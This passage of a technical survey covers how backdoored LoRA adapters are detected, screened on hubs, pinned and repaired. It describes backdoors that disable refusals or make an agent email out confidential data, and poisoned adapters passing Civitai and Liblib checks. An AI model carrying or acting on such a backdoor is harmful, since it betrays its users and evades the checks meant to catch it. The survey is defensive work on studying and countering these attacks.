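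The weak point is the false positive rate of 10.95%, or 92 of the 840 public adapters. A rate of about 10% is expected because the threshold is the 90th percentile of benign adapters. Raising the threshold to the 95th percentile cut the false positive rate to 5.2%, but it also lowered the share of backdoored adapters caught to 84.3%.

If Civitai scanned 868,069 new adapters a month at 3.4 seconds each, one machine would need about 34 days, but the scan would wrongly flag about 95,000 of the adapters.

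Even so, this is better evidence than most detectors have, because the benign adapters came from real sharing sites. However, the researchers assumed that all 840 were harmless.

They also trained benign adapters with the same settings as the backdoored ones, 120 for each attack where this was possible. The scanner flagged none of them, which is good evidence that it was not merely detecting the attackers' training settings.

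### Benign trigger words and failure cases

An advertised trigger word also produces a strong response, so it can rank high in the scan. The paper doesn't report how many of the 92 false positives were adapters responding to their own advertised words. A tester could remove those words from the candidates and examine the rest, though nobody seems to have measured how well this works.

The problem shows up in a second version of the scanner, which checks individual prompts while the model is in use. The researchers set its threshold using harmless prompts that contained the adapter's advertised word, which made a hidden trigger stand out less. This version caught only 69.0% of triggered prompts for MasqLoRA objects and 75.6% for styles, compared with 100% for both PoisonLoRA attacks.

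The scan missed a fifth of the VillanDiffusion adapters. Using the highest token score instead of the ratio would have caught them all, but the researchers rejected this because the VillanDiffusion adapters were trained on much more data than the public ones. The extra data partly explained the higher scores, and the same problem makes an update's size an unreliable sign of a backdoor. The trigger was still among the top five tokens for 98.3% of these adapters, so those tokens are worth testing even when the scanner doesn't flag the adapter.

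The scanner also missed the trigger "pass=9071" on two newer generators, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA. More than 900 related tokens had raised scores, so the top five did not stand out from the top 20. The scanner detected the trigger when it compared the top 1,000 with the top 4,000, but a user would not know in advance to do this. It needed no adjustment to detect the other triggers tested on these two models.

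The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was the base model for only 4% of the adapters in Africa and colleagues' survey. FLUX accounted for 69%. About a fifth of the surveyed adapters modified no attention layers, which are the only layers the denoising score uses.

The published tests don't include an attacker who tries to evade the scan. The method should be weaker against a trigger that appears in few training prompts, because the response to a trigger grows with how often it appears in training. It would probably also miss adapter pairs such as those in *LoRango*, where the hidden effect appears only with a second adapter.

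### Detectors for single prompts and whole models

Most earlier detectors for image generators check whether a prompt is triggering a backdoor or whether a complete model contains one. Someone downloading an adapter needs to know whether the adapter itself contains a backdoor.

| Detector | What it examines | Use on a downloaded adapter |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, GrainPS, NaviT2I | The model's internal activity during one prompt | Works with the adapter loaded, but only if the prompt contains the trigger |
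| UFID, BlackMirror | The images produced from one prompt | The same |
| TNC-Detect | Changes in the predicted noise during one prompt | Probably the same, but tested only on whole models |
| Elijah, TERD, Diff-Cleanse | A whole model, for triggers in an image or the starting noise | Does not directly apply to triggers in the text |
| TokenScanner | The adapter's response to each token | Designed for this |

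*Backdoor Sentinel* introduces TNC-Detect, which tracks the denoising network's prediction of the noise in the image at each step. The prediction normally changes smoothly between steps, but a trigger can cause a sudden jump. The detector learns the normal range of change from 500 clean prompts and flags any prompt that causes a change outside it. In a test on five attacks, Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 86%, compared with 75% for NaviT2I, 65% for UFID and at most 57% for T2IShield.

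These tools are more useful to a service that runs an adapter than to someone deciding whether to download it. For instance, an auditor can use TNC-Detect without seeing the model's weights if the service shares its noise predictions.

### Finding adapters for illegal imagery

Testers can check most adapters by generating images and looking at them, but if an adapter is suspected of producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), generating the images may itself be illegal. Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute therefore tried to use only an adapter's weights to identify what images it produces.

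The researchers trained and tested only on harmless adapters. They used the apparent age of people in synthetic face images as a stand-in for the property they wanted to detect. The adapters fell into adult, youth and child groups.

For each cross-attention update, the method keeps u₁, the output direction with the largest singular value. This direction describes what the update adds to the picture. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method concatenates the u₁ vectors from 16 value matrices into a list of 12,480 numbers and feeds it to a simple classifier.

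The classifier separated the three age groups with an AUROC of 0.993. On a broader set of 957 adapters covering seven kinds of subject, including birds and textures, the AUROC was 0.976. The method also worked on SDXL and FLUX, with a separate classifier for each.

In a comparison on the 957 adapters, the output direction u₁ scored 0.979, higher than two measures of strength, the singular values (0.959) and the Frobenius norms (0.850). The input direction v₁ scored only 0.822. Training settings varied at random between adapters, and u₁ predicted them no better than chance, so the classifier was not just detecting differences in training settings.

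The 0.993 is probably optimistic, however, because all the face images came from one dataset. Africa and colleagues tested the effect of changing datasets on bird adapters. The AUROC was 0.957 when the classifier's training covered birds from both datasets, but 0.77 or 0.85 when it covered only one and the classifier was tested on the other.

To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the age classifier on 627 harmless adapters for unrelated subjects. It gave none of them a probability above 70% for any age group, so the true false-alarm rate for adapters like these is probably below 0.5%. But the researchers trained all of these adapters themselves, each on a single subject, and adapters on a hub are more varied.

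The classifier could also identify an age group that an adapter showed only after a trigger word. The AUROC fell from 1.00 for adapters that showed the age group without a trigger to 0.83 for 60 that needed one, though it was still 0.96 for the child group. The paper compares the 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, but chance for an AUROC is 0.5, so the result is good, though closer to chance than that comparison suggests.

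A high score suggests that an adapter has learned to draw children. This is also true of an adapter made for a picture book, so the score does not show that an adapter is illegal. The study did not test whether the method can recognise the combination that makes material illegal, or examine changes to the text encoder. The researchers also found two moderately effective ways to evade the classifier and withheld the details. The method is therefore best suited to deciding which adapters specialists should review first.

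Another method runs the model without a prompt from many random starting points and classifies its internal activity. This requires a GPU, while the u₁ method needs only a CPU. The activity method had a slightly higher AUROC than the u₁ method across the seven subjects (0.986 against 0.976), but a lower one on age (0.967 against 0.993). Combining the two methods raised the AUROC across the seven subjects to between 0.993 and 0.995.

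### How much the metadata reveals

Adapter files often contain notes about their training, which could help a moderator. In the survey of 63,288 adapters, 21% had detailed records, including the learning rate, information about the training images and how often each trigger word appeared. Another 45% recorded only the base model, the length of training and one trigger word, and the rest varied. The level of detail depended mainly on which training program the adapter's creator used, so missing records are not a sign of bad intent.

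The records contain little evidence of hidden behaviour. Only 22 of the 13,224 detailed records combined a rare trigger word with another training setting that can help conceal a backdoor. That combination also has legitimate uses, and an attacker can edit or delete the records before uploading the file.

### What image hubs screen for

In 2025 Civitai banned models designed to generate the likeness of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. An earlier change, covered in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, had banned several categories of sexual content and depictions of self-harm. To enforce such rules, Civitai has to know what an adapter can generate, which a misleading description can hide.

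*Customization under Fire* tested the checks by uploading poisoned adapters to Civitai and to Liblib, another sharing site. All of them passed, and the backdoors worked when the sites' own image services ran the adapters. According to the paper, both sites screen the preview images and compare file hashes to catch people reposting someone else's model. Neither check examines what the weights do. An attacker can choose harmless previews, and changing the weights at all gives the file a new hash.

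The researchers kept the uploads private and deleted them afterwards, so the test doesn't show whether later rescans or user reports would have caught the adapters. They reported the problem twice to both sites, which acknowledged the reports but gave no detailed plans to fix it.

Hugging Face's scans, described earlier, would not catch a hidden trigger in an image adapter's weights either.

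## Ordering the checks and handling a suspicious adapter

Some checks take far more time and compute than others, so it makes sense to start with quick ones that can rule an adapter out. Reading the configuration takes a minute and can show that the adapter was made for a different base model, which makes it useless whether or not it has a backdoor. The file check also has to come first for safety, because every later check opens the files.

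| Check, in order | What a failure or flag justifies | What a pass justifies believing |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and files | Rejecting the adapter if it contains unexplained code or doesn't fit the base model | Loading the weights is unlikely to run code |
| Weight scores | Testing the adapter more thoroughly | A backdoor like those the scanner was trained on is less likely |
| Behavioural probes | Rejecting the adapter if the harmful change is repeatable | These particular inputs do not activate a backdoor |
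| The exact set to be deployed | Not deploying that set | This combination behaved properly in these tests |

### One adapter from download to decision

Suppose a law firm wants an adapter that makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct summarise contracts. It finds a popular one by an author nobody at the firm knows. (The adapter and its results are invented.)

The weights are in safetensors format, the scans are clean, and every A matrix has a matching B matrix. However, the configuration oddly lists a stranger's copy of Llama as the base model, and the chat template has one line that isn't in Meta's. Neither proves malice, and the firm can avoid both problems by using its own trusted copy of Llama with Meta's template. The firm continues, though it doesn't yet know anything about how the adapter behaves.

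Next, the firm scores the adapter's weights and compares the score with those of 300 benign adapters for the same base model. The new adapter scores higher than 98% of them. Six benign adapters score about as high, so the score is a reason for more testing but not for rejection.

The firm then summarises 60 contracts with and without the adapter, varying the company names, dates, governing law and wording of the request. None of these changes affects the summaries much more with the adapter than without it. This is reassuring but doesn't cancel the flag. In the earlier example of 100,000 hub adapters, the weight scan flagged 95 backdoored adapters and 1,998 benign ones. If probes expose 60% of those backdoors (a guess) and never wrongly reject a benign adapter, 38 backdoored and 1,998 benign adapters remain. The chance of a backdoor is then about 1 in 54, down from 1 in 22 after the flag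 but still almost 19 times the original 1 in 1,000.

Finally, the firm tests the set it plans to use, including its own house-style adapter and a 4-bit version of the base model. It repeats the probes and checks that the model still refuses harmful requests, and the set passes both checks.

The decision now depends on the alternatives and on what the adapter will be allowed to do. If an unflagged adapter summarises contracts nearly as well, the firm should use it instead. If not, the firm could reasonably accept the flagged adapter for summaries that a lawyer checks against the contract, but it shouldn't let the model send email. If the tests had shown a clear failure, such as the adapter leaving the liability clause out of 55 summaries when a certain company was named, compared with two for the base model, the firm should have rejected it without needing to know who was responsible.

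### Hubs, companies and single users

This order suits a company that admits a few adapters a year. It can spend hours on each one, and it knows which tasks, tools and documents to include in the tests.

A hub has to be more selective. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* argues that running every adapter is impractical when there are thousands and nobody knows the trigger. A hub can scan every file, score the weights of adapters for popular base models, and run only those that score high. Running the most downloaded adapters whatever their score would also be sensible, since the weight scan may miss an unfamiliar attack and a backdoor in one of these would reach the most people. If the weight scan flags an adapter, the hub could delay it or ask its author for more information, and block it only if someone can reproduce the harm.

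After checking the files, a single user should usually run a few dozen prompts with and without the adapter instead of scanning its weights. Collecting reference adapters to scan one download would take far more work. The user should also keep the adapter away from private data and from tools that can send or delete anything.

### Signing, pinned versions and permitted adapters

A file can still change after it is approved, so the usual protection is to record a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the SHA-256 digest, so a server can refuse any file whose digest doesn't match the approved one.

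Red Hat recommends identifying adapters by digest rather than by a label such as "latest", which can later point to a different file. It also recommends keeping approved adapters in a private store, because a server that downloads from a public hub each time it starts will receive any change the author makes. For example, a private copy of the Mir2k models made before November 26 would not have included the malicious chat template the account's owner added that day.

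The digests should cover every file the server uses. The configuration file contains α, so editing that file can double an adapter's strength without altering the weight file. Approval should also specify the base model's version and, if several adapters run together, each adapter and its strength.

Signing lets a company check who vouches for an adapter file. Red Hat suggests recording who trained the adapter, from which base model and on what data, then signing the result with a tool such as Cosign. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show that the adapter is harmless or that the record is true, since an attacker can sign a backdoored adapter. Signatures are most useful when the company already trusts the signer, such as its own training team.

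The last safeguard is a list of permitted adapters that the server enforces. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, can load named adapters when it starts. It accepts new ones while running only if someone sets `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`, an option labeled in vLLM's code as being for local development only. Red Hat, which sells a platform for enforcing such rules, advises companies to block any production server that has this option switched on. Red Hat's sample configuration loads an adapter from a folder with a version number in its name. The name doesn't guarantee what the folder contains, so a separate step has to check the adapter's digest before the server starts.

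### Rejecting or replacing a flagged adapter

Rejecting a flagged adapter is best when a good substitute exists, because it takes little effort and nobody has to establish whether the flag was right. The defender should keep the file, its digest, and any prompts that produced harmful behaviour so that the hub can reproduce the result.

If there is no substitute, the defender can train a new adapter from the clean base model on known data, which reuses none of the suspect adapter's weights. The data still needs checking, because about 25 poisoned examples were enough for Lelle's backdoor. It also shouldn't include answers generated by the suspect adapter, since the RogueMerge backdoor often survived distillation.

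### Repair by further training

The goal of repair is to remove a suspect adapter's backdoor while keeping its skill. Sun and colleagues tried three methods on an adapter that labels film reviews as positive or negative and has a backdoor that turns negative labels into positive ones.

| Repair | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.9% |
| Further training on clean examples | 9.8% | 93.9% |
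| Preference training (DPO) | 0% | 64.6% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.2% | 96.1% |

Fine-mixing blends the suspect model's weights with the clean base model's, then trains the result on clean data. The blending weakens the whole update, including the backdoor, as in Zhu and colleagues' repair of merged models. The training then restores the useful skill, but the clean data does not reinforce the backdoor.

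The 7.2% attack success rate is only 2.6 points above the 4.6% measured with no attack. The 0% for preference training is worse than it looks, because a model that called every review negative would also score 0%, and it would be right about half the time on a balanced test.

Further training on clean data is less dependable than this table suggests. *LoRAScan* reports that it reduced the average attack success rate on 75 adapters from 97.4% to 9.1%. But for Llama-3 adapters with a backdoor that switches off refusals, the rate fell only from 86% to 52%, and compliance with harmful requests that had no trigger rose from 3% to 52%. The trigger no longer made a difference because the training had damaged refusals in general.

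### Repair by steering

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. The method first computes the model's refusal direction, which is its average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones, both with and without the adapter. While the adapted model is answering, the patch adds a fixed vector in each of the last eight layers, mostly along the base model's refusal direction. Building the patch took about 15 seconds and required no knowledge of the trigger.

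They tested the patch on adapters trained for school maths, with five types of backdoor: one triggered by a fixed word, one by a hidden instruction, one by context, one by several parts appearing together, and one by any of several independent triggers. All five made the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate for the patch and three other repairs. Fine-pruning removes weights, and CROW trains the model to keep its internal activity consistent between layers.

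| Base model | No repair | Further training | Fine-pruning | CROW | LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 74.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 72.7% | 75.0% | 71.7% | 40.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 78.6% | 75.8% | 78.6% | 50.1% |

The patch lowered maths accuracy by only one or two points on average and clearly beat the alternatives, but the backdoor still worked 39% to 50% of the time. Further training did far worse here than in the other two studies, perhaps because Huo and colleagues used only as much clean data for it as for their patch.

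The patch was less effective on a second task, answering commonsense questions. The average attack success rate fell from 73.5% to 42.0% on Llama-3, but only from 78.6% to 71.1% on Mistral. An attacker who knows about the patch can prepare for it. When Huo and colleagues trained backdoored Llama-3 adapters to keep the base model's refusal direction, the patch reduced attack success from 79% to 62%, compared with 79% to 35% for ordinary backdoors.

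The choice of layers matters a great deal, since steering the middle layers eliminated the two backdoors tested but also reduced maths accuracy to 0%. Because the method strengthens refusals, there is little reason to expect it to stop a backdoor like Kaplan's, which emails data in response to a request the model has no reason to refuse.

A more general steering direction would be useful against such backdoors, but the evidence that one works is poor. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion weights, using a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting hidden behaviour. This direction worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a defender who knew the trigger could simply block it. *Ghost Hunt* also found that multiple-choice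 tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. The commonsense test in *LoRA-Patch* is multiple choice, so its unchanged accuracy is only weak evidence that the model still writes well.

### Removing directions from the weights

A third kind of repair edits the adapter itself. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, ran 12 ordinary instructions with and without added phrases and recorded how each phrase changed the output of each adapter matrix. They found the main direction u of these changes and removed it by replacing B with

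B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

On their standard benchmark, this reduced the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0% in under five seconds. The added phrase didn't have to be the trigger, and even polite endings such as "thank you" worked.

This happens because B stretches its input most along its strongest direction, so quite different phrases reveal nearly the same u. This helps when the strongest direction carries the backdoor. But in a benign adapter, the same procedure would remove the strongest thing the adapter had learned, which might be its useful skill. The procedure may also fail when a backdoor is spread evenly over several directions, as Fu and Gao report for one of the models they tested.

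They then trained the repaired adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass through the examples, attack success returned to between 92% and 100% for most of the existing repairs they tried, including LoRA-Patch. The clean base model stayed at 0% after the same training. The repaired adapters relearned the backdoor more easily because the edit changes only B. A still picks out the trigger, so training only has to restore the response.

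This is good evidence that a backdoor can remain even when the attack success rate is 0%. It isn't very worrying as an attack, because a user who never trains the adapter again is not exposed to it, and anyone able to train on poisoned examples could backdoor the clean base model in two passes.

Fu and Gao's own repair replaces six directions at once with directions from a benign adapter. This kept attack success at about 1% or less after one pass and 43% after two in their larger test. However, it leaves only two of the suspect adapter's eight original directions and requires a trustworthy adapter. A defender with the data to train a trustworthy adapter might as well use it to train a replacement.

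### Why a repair is hard to verify

All these studies measured attack success using the trigger, which the researchers knew but a defender usually doesn't. If 1,260 probes produce no harmful answers before or after the repair, the defender can't tell from these results whether the repair removed a backdoor, missed it, or had nothing to remove.

Searching for the trigger first doesn't work reliably enough to solve the problem. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark paper, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Even knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to a trigger with a meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

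Scanning the weights again is no substitute, because the repair may have changed the statistic that the scanner uses. For example, in an update with singular values 8, 1, 1 and 1, the largest value makes up 73% of the total. Removing the strongest direction leaves 1, 1 and 1, so the largest value's share falls to 33%. The repaired adapter looks much less suspicious, whether the removed direction held the backdoor or only a useful skill.

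To test a repair, the defender can plant a known backdoor in a similar adapter, apply the same repair and measure what remains. If the backdoor survives, the method isn't good enough. Even if it disappears, any backdoor in the suspicious adapter may use different directions or a different kind of trigger, so a repaired adapter should keep the restrictions it had before the repair.

### Running a suspect adapter under restrictions

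Restrictions on what the model can do help most, because they work even when the trigger is unknown. An email tool that accepts only company addresses would have stopped Kaplan's adapter from sending data outside. The sample network rule in Red Hat's article would not have stopped it, since that rule controls who can send requests to the model server, not what an agent sends out. For agents that write commands, Fu and Gao recommend a filter that analyses the structure of each command before it runs. Their filter blocked all six kinds of disguised command they tested.

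*LoRAScan*, developed mainly at Michigan Technological University, can add the prompt check described earlier without changing the adapter. Before deployment, it runs 40 ordinary prompts and measures the output of A wherever the adapter modifies the model. For each place, it combines the largest activation M among the prompt's tokens with the average activation ā:

s = M ln(1 + M/ā)

The score s is 18.3 if nine tokens have an activation of 1 and a tenth has 10, but only 6.9 if all ten have 10. It is therefore highest when one or two tokens produce an unusually strong response, as a trigger word might.

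The method then monitors only the 5% of places where s varied least on the ordinary prompts. This caught 98% of triggered prompts, compared with 81% when every place was monitored. Setup takes about 12 seconds, and each check takes about 0.03 seconds. With the check in place, triggered prompts produced the attacker's behaviour 1.5% of the time on average. For six other defences, which alter the model or the way it generates text, the average was 91%.

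The method wrongly rejected 3.4% of ordinary prompts, although its threshold should reject only about 0.1% if their scores follow a bell curve. At 10,000 ordinary prompts a day, 3.4% is about 340 refusals. The forty general prompts used to set the threshold were probably too few and too unlike the test prompts, so a company should try setting it with prompts from its own users.

The method also needs the adapter as a separate file, because merging it into the base model removes the output of A that the check reads. A trigger spread over a whole topic, like Kaplan's confidential compound data, might not produce a sharp spike on one or two tokens. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could train an adapter to smooth out its spikes, but they did not test this.
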